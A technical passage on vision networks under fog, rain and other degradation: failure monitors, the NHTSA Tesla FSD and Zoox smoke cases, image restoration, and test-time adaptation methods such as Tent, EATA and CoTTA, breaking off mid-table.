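Suppose a network processes 1,000 foggy images, labels 300 blurred shapes "car", and gets 630 of the other 700 images right. Its accuracy is 93% if the blurred shapes are cars and 63% if they are vans. The images and outputs are the same in both cases, so any estimator that works without labels gives the same estimate for both, and must be wrong by at least 15 percentage points in one of them.

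Garg and colleagues prove more generally that, without assumptions about the shift, estimating a classifier's accuracy is as hard as finding the best possible classifier. The example shows why. With an estimator that always worked, someone could change the classifier's answer on the 300 shapes from "car" to "van", check whether the estimated accuracy went up, and so learn the correct labels from unlabelled images alone.

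All methods therefore rely on an assumption, such as that errors balance around a confidence threshold, or that agreement between models follows the same line as accuracy. An engineer with a simulator can at least test the assumption in simulated fog, where labels are available, by running the estimator without them and comparing its estimate with the true accuracy. If the estimate is 80% and the true accuracy is 60%, there is no reason to trust the estimator in real fog. Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, as with any test in simulation.

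### Judging a single image

For a single image, the most common signal is again the network's confidence. A monitor raises an alarm when the largest softmax share is below some value. This is cheap and often helps, but softmax discards information. The earlier example scores of 5, 2 and 1 give a largest share of 93.6%, but so do scores of 2, −1 and −2, because softmax depends only on the differences between them. If unfamiliar images tend to produce low scores overall, the share won't reveal it. The energy score keeps this information by computing

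log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

from the scores z, usually with a minus sign in front. It gives 5.07 for the first set of scores and 2.07 for the second.

Feature-distance methods look inside the network instead. They record the activations h of a late layer for the training images and measure how far the activations of a new image are from them. A simple version takes the distance to the k-th nearest training image. The Mahalanobis distance uses the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely the activations spread in each direction:

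d(x) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

For a single activation with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, a value of 8 has a distance of 3. If the standard deviation were 10, the same value would have a distance of 0.3, because such values would be common in training.

Researchers call these out-of-distribution scores. They measure how unusual an input is, which is related to but different from whether the network's answer is wrong. In the previous section's highway comparison, Meta's SAM3 scored higher in fog than in direct sunlight, so an alarm for every foggy image would have interrupted a network that was working well. Networks also make mistakes on ordinary images.

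A monitor that detects unfamiliar images perfectly can still miss most of a network's errors. In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 images look familiar, and the network gets 5% of them wrong, or 45 images. It gets 30% of the other 100 wrong, or 30 images. A monitor that flagged exactly those 100 unfamiliar images would catch 30 of the 75 errors, and 70 of its alarms would be for images the network got right. A better out-of-distribution score wouldn't improve these results, because the monitor already separates familiar from unfamiliar images perfectly.

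### Measuring the damage to the image

Unlike a classifier, which always gives an answer, an object detector in thick fog may find nothing, leaving no low-confidence detection to set off an alarm. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) points out that an empty result doesn't mean the detector is perceiving the scene reliably. It also argues that the usual out-of-distribution scores often respond to unfamiliar content rather than poor image quality, flagging a sharp picture of an unfamiliar scene and passing a blurred picture of a familiar one.

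Their monitor is meant to respond to image quality and ignore content. It takes activations from several layers of an existing detector, because light noise shows up mostly in the early layers while severe damage also reaches the later ones. A small added network turns them into a list of numbers of length one, the embedding z. The training works like this:

1. The program takes two different clean pictures, say a kitchen and a street, and damages both with the same chain of effects, such as a certain blur followed by a certain amount of noise.
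2. It adjusts the added network so that the two embeddings move closer together.
3. It pushes the embeddings of differently damaged pictures apart. These include copies that the program has shrunk and enlarged again, which show the same scene with less detail.

The loss for a pair a and b is a cross-entropy in which the partner plays the part of the correct category:

ℓ(a, b) = −log( exp(sim(a, b)/c) / Σₖ exp(sim(a, k)/c) )

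Here sim is the similarity of two embeddings, k runs over the other embeddings in the batch, and c is a constant. With c = 0.5, a similarity of 0.9 to the partner and 0.1 to one other picture gives a loss of 0.18. Since the kitchen and the street share only the damage, the added network can lower its loss only by representing the damage. Becker and colleagues call the resulting arrangement of embeddings a degradation manifold.

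The average embedding of clean training pictures serves as a reference point μ, and the score of a new picture is

S(x) = 1 − z · μ

For lists of length one, this is 0 if z and μ point in the same direction and 0.5 if the angle between them is 60°. The monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold. The engineer sets this threshold using clean validation pictures, so that the rate of false alarms is acceptable. A new camera may require a new threshold.

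Becker and colleagues left the original detector unchanged and put the monitor in a separate branch, because a detector should find the same car whether the picture is sharp or blurred, while the monitor has to respond to the blur. They tried the method on four detectors, three from the YOLO family and RT-DETR. The main test used different effects from those in training, which makes it a fairer test of unseen conditions. They report that the score separated clean from damaged pictures well, including on other datasets and in real weather.

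Their measure of separation, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen damaged picture gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random scores would give 0.5 and a perfect monitor 1. A high AUROC doesn't show that the alarms coincide with missed objects, because the score would be just as high for damage that the detector handles easily. Becker and colleagues state that predicting individual errors is not their goal. To use the monitor in a car, an engineer would still have to find the score at which the detector starts to miss pedestrians.

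Even a low false alarm rate per frame can produce frequent alarms. At ten frames a second, a rate of 1% means six false alarms a minute. Requiring several suspicious frames in a row before raising an alarm can reduce this number, but it also delays the response to real fog.

### Predicting the network's performance

A more direct approach is to train a monitor on the network's failures. Langford's method, Enlil, does this and produces monitors he calls behaviour oracles. It builds on the same idea as Enki, his search for raindrops and other contexts with varied effects. Enlil generates simulated contexts, records how well the original network performs in them, and trains a second network to predict that performance from the image. The prediction is a category, such as little effect, degraded or seriously impaired. Labels are needed only during training.

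An oracle of this kind can learn that a large drop in one corner of the image is harmless while a smaller one in the middle is harmful. A score for image damage might rank the large drop as worse. Langford tested oracles for object detectors on two collections of driving recordings, KITTI and the Waymo Open Dataset, and also demonstrated them on his small rover.

An oracle's accuracy can be misleading when failures are rare. Suppose an oracle correctly judges 90% of the images in every category, and the detector is seriously impaired on 50 of 1,000 images. The oracle catches 45 of these, but it also raises 95 false alarms on the other 950, so about two alarms in three are false. Testing on a balanced set, with as many harmful contexts as harmless ones, would hide this high share of false alarms.

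The larger problem is that the oracle is itself a trained network. It was trained on simulated raindrops, and salt on the lens may cause it to fail along with the detector it monitors. High accuracy on other simulated contexts doesn't rule this out, because those come from the same simulator. It seems sensible to combine an oracle with a general score for unfamiliar or damaged images. The oracle can then cover the simulated conditions, and the score can flag images that resemble none of them.

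Both still depend on the same camera image, so a radar or a second camera in a different position provides more independent evidence. If the radar detects a solid object 40 m ahead and the camera network detects none, at least one of them is wrong, and the car can slow down before anyone knows which. Monitoring is harder when the network keeps adapting during use, because a threshold set for the original weights may no longer fit.

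### After the alarm

An alarm prevents harm only if it leads to a useful response. In a car with a driver, the usual response is to hand over control. The monitor has to detect the condition, the car has to warn the driver, and the driver has to look up, understand the situation and brake. If detection takes one second and the driver takes another three, a car at 100 km/h travels 111 m before the brakes come on. In fog with 100 m visibility, it may already have reached an obstacle that was out of sight when the four seconds began. An earlier, less certain alarm can therefore be more useful than an accurate one that comes late.

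A system without a driver can slow down or stop, which is usually fine for a robot arm or a rover in a field. But a car that stops on a motorway in fog may be hit from behind, so the safe response depends on the place as well as the image. It is better to keep the car out of that situation, which is one reason to limit where and when a system runs.

Langford's rover responded in a more graded way. Its software contained a goal model, which breaks an aim such as driving safely into requirements that the rover can check during operation. He relaxed some of these so that the rover could partly satisfy them. The oracle's prediction was one of the inputs, and the rover could adapt its behaviour when it no longer met its requirements.

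The system can also switch to another network that engineers have prepared for the condition. In a later demonstration, Langford combined the oracles with networks he had retrained on simulated conditions. Switching has an advantage over changing the original network because the original still runs in clear weather with its old weights. Performance there stays the same as long as the system picks the right network.

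That condition is stricter than it sounds. Suppose the original network is 90% accurate in clear weather and 60% in fog, while a specialised one reaches 75% and 80%. A selector chooses correctly 95% of the time in both kinds of weather, and fog makes up 2% of all driving:

| | Clear weather | Fog | Average over all driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network only | 90.0% | 60.0% | 89.4% |
| With switching | 89.3% | 79.0% | 89.0% |

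Switching gains 19 points in fog but slightly lowers the overall average, because clear weather is much more common and the selector sometimes makes mistakes. Switching may still be the right choice if errors in fog are more dangerous. The selector can also be made more accurate by using several consecutive images, since fog persists from one frame to the next.

The selector has to identify the condition, not just detect that something is wrong. Becker and colleagues have tentative evidence that their embeddings could help. In a two-dimensional plot of pictures at the highest severity, different kinds of damage formed separate groups, although the training used no labels for them. Mild or mixed damage would be a harder test, and such a plot can make groups look more separate than they are.

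### Tesla's warning system

Tesla's cars contain a monitor of this kind, and US regulators are investigating whether it works. Tesla's driver-assistance system, sold as Full Self-Driving (FSD), uses only cameras to observe the road, and a human driver has to supervise it. In mid-2021, when Tesla began to move from cameras and radar to cameras alone, it introduced what regulators call a degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver.

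On 18 March 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an engineering analysis (EA26002) of Tesla's FSD. The opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no warning until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

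NHTSA knows little about the updates so far. Tesla began developing one on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened the previous November. By Tesla's analysis, this update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting.

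Tesla also said in an April 2025 earnings call that a new capability called "direct photon-counting" eliminates the loss of performance that glare causes. NHTSA cites the call in its summary of the preceding investigation, which has the same title, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Nothing in the description suggests that the capability would help with fog or dust, where less light from the object reaches the camera.

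In July the agency sent Tesla a long list of questions, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Many of them are the questions an engineer would ask about any monitor:

- how many true and false alarms it produced, and how many degraded images it missed or clear ones it correctly passed
- how many training, validation and test examples showed fog, glare or airborne dust
- how much time passed between the first sign of poor visibility, its recognition, the warning and the handover
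- whether changes that reduced false braking made the system miss more real cases

In the letter, NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed the warning from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. A monitor that judges the image correctly can still fail if the driver doesn't notice its warning. NHTSA also asks about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to the limits of driving with cameras alone. It asks, too, whether public statements match the system's abilities, including Elon Musk's post that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions".

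The answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) says that Tesla asked for more time on some of them and that the agency agreed on 6 August. EcoloAuto's *L'enquête de la NHTSA sur le FSD de Tesla*, citing Reuters, reported that Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for comment when the analysis opened. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described the analysis as still under way. An engineering analysis can lead to a recall, but it is not a finding that the product is defective.

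The nine crashes show that a monitor on public roads has missed ordinary conditions such as glare, and that it sometimes reacted too late for a driver to use the warning. They can't show how often the monitor fails, because a timely warning usually prevents the crash and so leaves no crash report. Calculating a failure rate would require knowing how often FSD encountered poor visibility and what the monitor did each time, which is why the counts in the agency's letter matter.

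### Zoox and the smoke

Zoox's robotaxis have no driver to hand control to. On 20 June 2026, one of them apparently drove into a fire scene obscured by smoke. *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke and Fire* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the company then voluntarily recalled all of its autonomous vehicles (NHTSA file 26E044).

The recall consisted of a software update for 105 vehicles. In the Turkish report *Zoox, dumanlı acil durum senaryosunda zorlanan robotaksisi için yazılım geri çağırması yayınladı*, Zoox says that the update has solved the problem, that this was the first incident of its kind, and that it is cooperating with the agency. The car was empty and nobody reported an injury. Campbell (2026), in *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*, notes that NHTSA had recently called on makers of autonomous vehicles to improve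 how their cars respond in emergencies.

Unlike Tesla's cars, Zoox's robotaxis carry lidar and radar as well as cameras. The extra sensors evidently don't remove the need to recognise a dangerous situation, and dense smoke scatters lidar's laser light too. A human driver who sees smoke expects fire engines, hoses and people on the road, and keeps away even if the lane ahead looks free. A monitor that only measures image quality would miss these hazards and might let the car continue as soon as the view cleared a little.

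The claim that the problem is solved comes from Zoox itself. Checking it would require test runs in smoke of different densities, with and without emergency vehicles, and in harmless steam from a manhole, because a robotaxi that stops for every cloud of smoke or steam would soon block a street.

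## Can the input be corrected and the weights left alone?

Once a monitor has flagged a foggy image, the system can try to remove the fog and pass the cleaned image to the original network. This suits a network whose weights nobody can or should change, such as one rented over the internet, certified by a regulator, or shared by several products. If the correction runs only after an alarm, the network behaves exactly as before on all other images. The correction can introduce errors of its own, so the whole system needs a new assessment even if the network is already certified.

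### Restoration before recognition

Restoration programs estimate the clear picture from the damaged one. Dehazing removes fog and haze, deraining removes rain streaks or drops, and low-light enhancement brightens dark pictures. Many older dehazing programs invert the fog formula by subtracting the fog's own brightness and dividing the rest by the transmission, which they have to estimate from the picture. Many newer ones are networks trained on pairs of clear and artificially fogged pictures.

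Dehazing recovered part of the lost accuracy in a test of eight programs by Pei, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Does Haze Removal Help CNN-based Image Classification?* They added artificial haze to Caltech-256, a collection of about 30,000 photographs in 257 categories. These are the results for AlexNet in the densest haze:

| Training images | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Clear | 71.7% |
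| Clear | Hazy | 21.7% |
| Clear | Hazy, then dehazed by the best program | 42.5% |
| Hazy | Hazy | 51.9% |

The paper concludes that dehazing doesn't help classification much, because a classifier trained and tested on dehazed images did about as well as one trained and tested on hazy ones. That conclusion applies only when the network can be retrained. When the weights were fixed, the best dehazing program nearly doubled the network's accuracy.

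Results on real rain are worse. In *Single Image Deraining*, Li, Araujo and colleagues (2019) ran five deraining programs on about 4,500 rainy photographs from cars and surveillance cameras, then passed the results to four unchanged object detectors. Deraining lowered the detection score in 35 of the 40 combinations of program, detector and photo set. On the car photographs, the score of the best detector, YOLO-V3, fell from 27.8% to between 23.8% and 26.7%, depending on the program. The main exception was Faster R-CNN, whose score rose from 16.5% to 23.4% with one of the programs.

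A mismatch between the programs and the photographs may have contributed to this. The paper describes the car photographs as closest to drops on the lens and the surveillance photographs as closest to rain with mist. But it reports using programs trained on rain and mist for the car photographs, and on raindrops for the surveillance photographs. Unless this is a slip in the text, the programs were removing the wrong kind of rain. An engineer facing an unseen condition could easily make the same mistake.

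More recent restoration networks can do much better, at least in simulation. In *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog*, Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues (2026) ran foggy images through a dehazing network called DehazeFormer before passing them to detectors for small drones in the sky. Restoration consistently recovered part of the performance that detectors trained on clear images lost in fog. They also measured tracking on video, with a score that starts at 1 and falls with every missed drone, false alarm or mixed-up identity. In one video, moderate fog reduced the smallest detector's score from 1.00 to 0.27, and restoration brought it back to 0.99. In the densest fog, restoration raised it only from 0 to 0.28.

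Restoration can also make detection worse. On the same video with the densest fog, it lowered another detector's score from 0.58 to 0.11. Half of that detector's training images were foggy, so it could already handle fog but not the altered look of restored images. The good results should also be read with some caution, because the dehazing network was trained on fog from the same simulation that produced the test images.

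Restoration can also help with closed networks. *Heavy Rain Image Restoration* (2019) reports that removing heavy rain improved the results of Google's Vision API, a closed recognition service. But *Remote Sensing Image Dehazing* (2026) found that when a detector had trained on clear images, its accuracy varied noticeably with the dehazing method, so anyone who adds a restoration program should test it together with the network it is meant to help.

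### Why a clearer picture may not help

Researchers often measure restoration quality with the peak signal-to-noise ratio,

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE),

where MSE is the average squared difference between the pixels of the restored and the true clear picture. Higher values are better. Suppose a restored street scene of 1,242 by 375 pixels has an MSE of 65, which gives 30.0 decibels. If the program also erases a distant pedestrian of 300 pixels who differs from the background by 40 brightness steps, the MSE rises by about 1 and the score falls to 29.9. Making the whole picture 5 steps too bright would lower the score to about 28.6, although most networks would hardly be affected.

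A restored image can look good to people and still be hard for a network, which may depend on fine texture that the restoration program smoothed away. Restoration can also leave halos or odd colours that people ignore but that never occurred in the training data, so the image differs from both clear and foggy ones.

Experiments mostly find a weak link between image quality and recognition. Pei and colleagues ranked their eight dehazing programs by PSNR, a second quality measure and classification accuracy. Across five haze levels, the correlations between quality and accuracy ranged from −0.52 to 0.69, and with only eight programs, none is statistically significant. They also sorted 2,570 dehazed images by eye into better and worse halves and found no significant difference in accuracy between the two.

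In the deraining study, 11 people compared restored pictures and ranked the program CGAN first for rain streaks and second for rain with mist. YOLO-V3 scored lowest on CGAN's pictures for both sets of photographs, yet CGAN also helped Faster R-CNN so much. The same restored pictures can evidently help one network and harm another.

*RestoreX-AI* (2022) tested real photographs of fog, rain, snow and dust and found that clearer pictures sometimes made detection harder. *FriendNet* (2024) cites several studies that found no apparent correlation between image quality and detection. However, *Bridging the Gap Between Computational Photography and Visual Recognition* (2019) cites work by Gondal and colleagues in which perceived quality and recognition were correlated. Both findings could be right if quality helps to choose between image-correction programs that differ greatly but not among similarly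 good ones.

*Benchmarking Single Image Dehazing and Beyond* (2017) argues that dehazing for recognition should aim to help the task, not to reproduce pixels accurately. *Enhance Visual Recognition under Adverse Conditions via Deep Networks* (2017) supports this with an experiment suggesting that features good for reproducing pixels aren't necessarily good for classification. Liu, Cheng and colleagues trained the first two layers of a small network to reconstruct clean pictures, froze them, and trained the remaining layers to classify. Compared with training every layer for classification, this reduced accuracy on low-resolution pictures from 60.8% to 46.9%, though it raised accuracy on very noisy ones from 33.5% to 38.6%.

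### Rebuilding the image by diffusion

A dehazing network has learned to remove haze and may be useless against salt on the lens. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Source*, avoid this problem with a method that needs no examples of the damage. They use a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into pictures step by step, and train it only on clean images. Diffusion-driven adaptation then works like this:

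1. The program adds random noise to the damaged image x, giving √a · x + √(1−a) · ε. Here ε is the noise, and a smaller a means more of it. The noise drowns fine detail, including fine damage.
2. The diffusion model removes the noise in many small steps. It fills in detail that is typical of clean pictures, because it has learned from nothing else.
3. At every step, the program shrinks and enlarges both the original image and the current estimate of the clean picture, so that only their coarse structure remains. It then nudges the picture to reduce the difference between the two.
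4. The classifier processes the original and the rebuilt image. The program averages the two sets of shares and picks the category with the highest average.

If the network gives "car" 40% and "van" 35% for the original image, and 10% and 80% for the rebuilt one, the answer is "van", with an average of 57.5%. If the rebuilt image is unrecognisable, the network will often spread its percentages over many categories, and the answer then depends on the original image.

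There must be enough noise to remove the damage, but not so much that the object disappears too. The coarse comparison makes it easier to do both. Using only the rebuilt image, ResNet-50 reached 48.7% on noisy images with the comparison and 19.5% without it.

On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, the full method raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 18.7% to 29.7%. Stronger networks gained less; ConvNeXt-B, for example, rose from 45.6% to 49.4%. On a second benchmark, with corruptions chosen to differ from those in ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 gained 3.6 points while two newer networks each lost up to a point. The program treats every image separately, so it works on a single image and can handle a mixture of conditions, whereas methods that update a network's normalisation statistics need a suitable batch of images.

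The method is weak on fog and low contrast, which matters for driving. Without the averaging in step 4, accuracy under these corruptions dropped sharply. A likely reason is that fog changes the coarse structure of a picture, which step 3 preserves.

The method is also slow. Rebuilding and classifying one image took 13.5 seconds on a graphics card from 2018, during which a car at 50 km/h covers 188 m. A faster version took 2.4 seconds and reached 27.0% instead of 29.7%. Current hardware would shorten both times, but a car's camera captures many frames a second. The method is easier to use when results aren't needed immediately, such as for a day's pictures from a wildlife camera.

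Gao and colleagues warn that the diffusion model may change the content of an image as well as its quality. Small objects are most at risk. If the program shrinks the image by a factor of four, a pedestrian 3 pixels wide and 8 tall is reduced to about two pixels, and a rebuilt image without her would pass the coarse comparison almost as well as one that included her. The model could also turn a patch of fog into a person. Their tests wouldn't reveal much of this, because the tests measured classification, where each photograph has a single label. Before using the method with a detector, an engineer should check for lost and added objects, as with generated test images.

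### One correction for all images

Instead of rebuilding each image, one can add the same fixed pattern to all of them. Kim, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Meta Input*, learn such a pattern m, with one value for every input value of the image, by solving

m* = argmin over m of E[ℓ(f(x + m), y)]

Here x and y are images from the new environment and their labels, f is the original network, and ℓ is the loss. Gradient descent adjusts only the pattern. Correcting an image afterwards takes one addition per pixel value.

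A little data can be enough for simple tasks. A network trained on one collection of handwritten digits correctly classified 34.3% of another collection. A pattern learned from 1% of the new collection's training images, about 600 digits, raised this to 80.5%. On CIFAR-10 with moderate noise, using 500 images raised accuracy from 60.8% to 75.5%.

Fog on street scenes was harder to correct. A detector scored 35.6% on clear Cityscapes images and 23.5% on the artificially foggy version. The pattern raised the foggy score to 25.5% when trained on a tenth of the foggy training images and to 26.4% when trained on all of them, recovering about a quarter of the loss.

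The arithmetic of the first layer helps to explain this limit. Adding m to the input changes Wx + b to

W(x + m) + b = Wx + (b + Wm)

The pattern therefore has the same effect as new biases in the first layer. It can cancel some of the brightness that fog typically adds at each place in the picture, but it can't restore contrast, which would require multiplication. The pattern also stays the same when the distances in the scene change.

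Most of these experiments used labelled images. In a lip-reading test without labels, Kim and colleagues treated the network's own answers as correct when its confidence exceeded 90%. This reduced the share of wrong words for new speakers from 11.1% to 7.7%. This method is riskier in fog if the network makes confident mistakes, because the pattern would then reinforce them.

The method runs gradient descent through the network, so the user needs either a copy to run or a service that returns gradients, although the paper presents the method as needing no knowledge of the network's architecture. A user who can see only the network's outputs could estimate the gradient by changing one input value at a time. Even for a tiny CIFAR-10 image, this would take more than 3,000 queries per step, though rougher estimates would need fewer.

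Visual prompts are closely related. A visual prompt can be a learned frame that surrounds the picture without changing it, or a few learned lists of numbers that enter the network together with the image patches. The idea of learning a frame goes back to an attack in which Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) made a network trained on ordinary photographs classify handwritten digits. Developers train prompts the same way as the meta input, so they need similar data and gradients. For the lists of numbers, they also need access to the network's internal input format.

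### Running some layers again

One can also change the network's computation without changing the image or the weights. *GramLoop* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, August 2026) tried this on DINOv3, a vision network with 7 billion weights. DINOv3 divides an image into patches, describes each patch with a list of numbers and refines these lists in 40 successive blocks of layers. Smaller added networks then use the refined lists to detect objects or label pixels.

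GramLoop first runs the network normally and records how similar every pair of patches is at the end. It then takes the features that have left a group of three middle blocks and sends them through the same three blocks again. This produces a proposed change for each patch. To judge the proposal, the program runs it through the remaining blocks and measures the drift d, the average squared change in a patch's similarities to all the patches. Each patch then accepts a share of its proposed change,

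gₚ = exp(−dₚ / median of all d)

so a patch with no drift accepts all of it, one with median drift 37%, and one with three times the median only 5%. After two such rounds, the network computes its final output from the adjusted features.

The gains are very small:

| Test | DINOv3 | With GramLoop |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, six natural shifts | 66.26 | 66.52 |
| Detection, 15 corruptions | 54.90 | 54.99 |
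| Segmentation, clean images | 62.55 | 62.72 |
| Segmentation, 15 corruptions | 56.56 | 56.61 |
| Segmentation, fog only | 61.36 | 61.37 |
| Segmentation, snow only | 58.49 | 58.48 |

On the segmentation images, the corruptions lower DINOv3's score by about 6 points on average, and GramLoop recovers 0.05 points. It helps more on clean images than on corrupted ones, so it seems to be a slight general improvement rather than a repair for bad weather. A statistical test suggests that the average gains under corruption are not due to chance. Part of the larger gain on natural shifts may come from selection, because the paper reports the best of the variants it compared on that same benchmark. GramLoop also almost doubles the processing time per image, from 2.73 to 5.35 seconds. An engineer with a weather problem has little reason to use the method in its present form.

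### What the image no longer contains

Every correction in this section works with what the camera recorded. Information theory puts a strict limit on this. If y is the correct answer, x' the damaged image and r any restoration program, then

I(y; r(x')) ≤ I(y; x')

where I measures how much the image reveals about the answer. Restoration can put the information into a form that a fixed network handles better, which is how dehazing nearly doubled AlexNet's accuracy in dense haze. A restoration network also contributes general knowledge about pictures, for instance that cars have wheels, but it can't know whether this particular patch of fog hides a car.

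The pedestrian in the earlier example, 60 m away in fog with β = 0.06, differed from the wall behind her by about 3 brightness steps. Suppose the camera's noise is about 1 step. Dehazing divides both by the transmission of 2.7%, which raises the contrast to about 100 steps and the noise to about 37. She looks far clearer, but she stands out from the noise no better than before.

Brightening a night picture has the same problem. A pixel that catches 9 photons on average typically varies by about 3 because photons arrive at random. Multiplying the count by ten gives 90 with a variation of 30, whereas a pixel that really caught 90 photons would vary by only about 9. Headlights or a longer exposure help because they bring more photons to the sensor, and wiping a dirty lens recovers details that no program could. Earlier video frames may also show what a raindrop has just covered, if the scene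 hasn't changed much.

Another sensor can supply information that the camera has lost. Car radar works well in fog because its waves are a few millimetres long, much longer than a fog droplet is wide. Pouladi and colleagues cite work by Bijelic and colleagues in which combining different kinds of sensor improved object detection in fog and other bad weather missing from the training data.

The camera network can keep its weights if radar has its own detector and the system merges the two sets of results. If the camera misses 40% of the cars in fog, the radar misses 20% and these misses are independent, both sensors miss only 8% of the cars. In practice the misses are correlated, because small and distant objects are hard for both. Accepting every detection from either sensor also keeps the false alarms from both.

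## Can a network adapt to unlabelled data as it runs?

Test-time adaptation changes a trained network during use, from unlabelled inputs alone. When a car drives in fog, for example, a program can use the unlabelled images it records to measure how fog changes the network's activations, and adjust the network accordingly. Unlike dehazing, this needs no simulated fog and no second network to clean the images.

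### Stored statistics

Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers. The layer before them produces a number of channels, each of which responds to one kind of pattern, such as vertical edges, at every place in the picture. For each channel, batch normalisation computes

h' = γ · (h − μ)/σ + β

where h is an incoming value, μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are a scale and a shift learned in training. During training, μ and σ come from the current batch, the group of images that the network processes together. The layer also keeps running averages of both, and after delivery it applies these stored values to every image.

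Fog weakens edges, so a channel that responds to edges will produce lower and more uniform values than it did in training. Suppose its stored mean is 5 and its stored deviation 2, but in fog the values have a mean of 2 and a deviation of 0.5. With γ = 1 and β = 0, the layer's output depends on the statistics like this:

| Statistics used | μ | σ | Mean of output | Deviation of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
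| Stored | 5 | 2 | −1.5 | 0.25 |
| Re-estimated in fog | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Blend of both | 2.6 | 1 | −0.6 | 0.5 |

In clear weather the output has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about half the values are positive. In fog, with the stored statistics, a value would have to lie six standard deviations above the mean to be positive. The usual activation function replaces negative numbers with zero, so almost nothing from this channel reaches the next layer. Re-estimating μ and σ from the foggy images restores the channel's signal without changing any learned weights.

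A small batch gives unreliable statistics, however. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) therefore treats the stored values as a starting point and blends them with the new ones:

μ = (N·μ_stored + n·μ_new) / (N + n), and likewise for σ²

n is the number of images in the batch, and N is the number of images the stored values count as. The last row of the table uses N = 16 and n = 64. For a single image, the same N would give the stored values 94% of the weight. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) found at about the same time that updating only the statistics makes networks considerably more robust to corruptions.

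### Tent: training for confidence

The method in *Tent* (2020) re-estimates the statistics and also trains γ and β during use. There are no labels from which to compute the usual loss, so Tent minimises the entropy of the network's predictions,

H = −Σₖ pₖ · log pₖ

where pₖ is the share for category k. Entropy is high when the network spreads its shares evenly and zero when one category gets everything. With two categories, shares of 60% and 40% give 0.67, and shares of 90% and 10% give 0.33. For each batch, Tent computes the average entropy and takes one gradient step on γ and β, leaving all other weights alone. In a vision network with 86 million weights, this means adjusting only about 40,000 numbers, by the count of Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MoETTA*.

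The reasoning is that confident answers are right more often than uncertain ones. All images share the same γ and β, so a change that makes many correct answers more decisive may also move uncertain images towards the right category. But nothing in the formula refers to the right category. For two categories, let z be the first one's lead in score and p its share. The gradient is then

∂H/∂z = −z · p · (1 − p)

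A step to reduce entropy increases the lead of whichever category is ahead, the first if z is positive and the second if z is negative. Tent therefore depends on the network being mostly right at the start.

Entropy can also fall without any answer changing. Doubling the earlier scores of 5, 2 and 1 raises the largest share from 93.6% to 99.7% but leaves the categories in the same order.

### Keeping the adaptation stable

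Three well-known methods try to make Tent's approach more dependable. EATA chooses which images to learn from. According to the survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024), its developers found that adapting on images with high entropy can hurt performance. EATA therefore skips an image if its entropy exceeds a threshold, for example 0.4 times the logarithm of the number of categories, which is 0.92 for ten categories. Shares of 70%, 20% and 10% have an entropy of 0.80 and pass, while shares of 50%, 30% and 20% have an entropy of 1.03 and don't. EATA also skips images whose predictions resemble earlier ones, and it adds a penalty against forgetting:

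λ · Σᵢ Fᵢ · (wᵢ − wᵢ⁰)²

The sum covers the adjustable numbers wᵢ, whose original values are wᵢ⁰. Fᵢ estimates how strongly the network's answers on ordinary images depend on wᵢ, so the important numbers stay close to their original values.

SAR keeps the entropy filter and looks for flat regions. A solution is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the entropy. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes the objective as a minimax problem:

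minimise over w the maximum of H(w + e) over all small changes e

SAR takes a small step that raises the entropy, computes the gradient there and applies it to the weights from before that step. One badly chosen batch should then do less damage. If the loss collapses, SAR restores the original weights.

CoTTA, designed for conditions that keep changing, uses two copies of the network. The teacher labels each image by averaging its predictions over several altered versions, and the student trains on these labels. The teacher's weights are a slow average of the student's:

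w_teacher ← a · w_teacher + (1 − a) · w_student

With a = 0.999, one bad update to the student moves the teacher's weights only a thousandth of the way towards the student's. CoTTA also resets a random selection of weights to their original values at every step. If each weight has a 1% chance of being reset per step, about 63% of them will have been reset at least once after 100 steps.

### Seventy-five conditions on CIFAR-10-C

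A benchmark average can hide conditions in which adaptation makes a network worse. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, looked for such conditions in CIFAR-10-C, the small-image counterpart of ImageNet-C. Its 15 corruptions at five severities give 75 conditions of 10,000 images each. They compared an unchanged convolutional network (WideResNet-28-10) with re-estimated statistics, Tent and their own version of EATA. Each method started every condition with a fresh copy of the network and processed 200 images at a time.

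| Severity | Unchanged | Statistics only | Tent | EATA version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9% | 90.4% | 90.9% | 90.4% |
| 2 | 81.3% | 88.3% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 3 | 74.9% | 86.5% | 87.6% | 86.6% |
| 4 | 67.6% | 83.4% | 84.8% | 83.5% |
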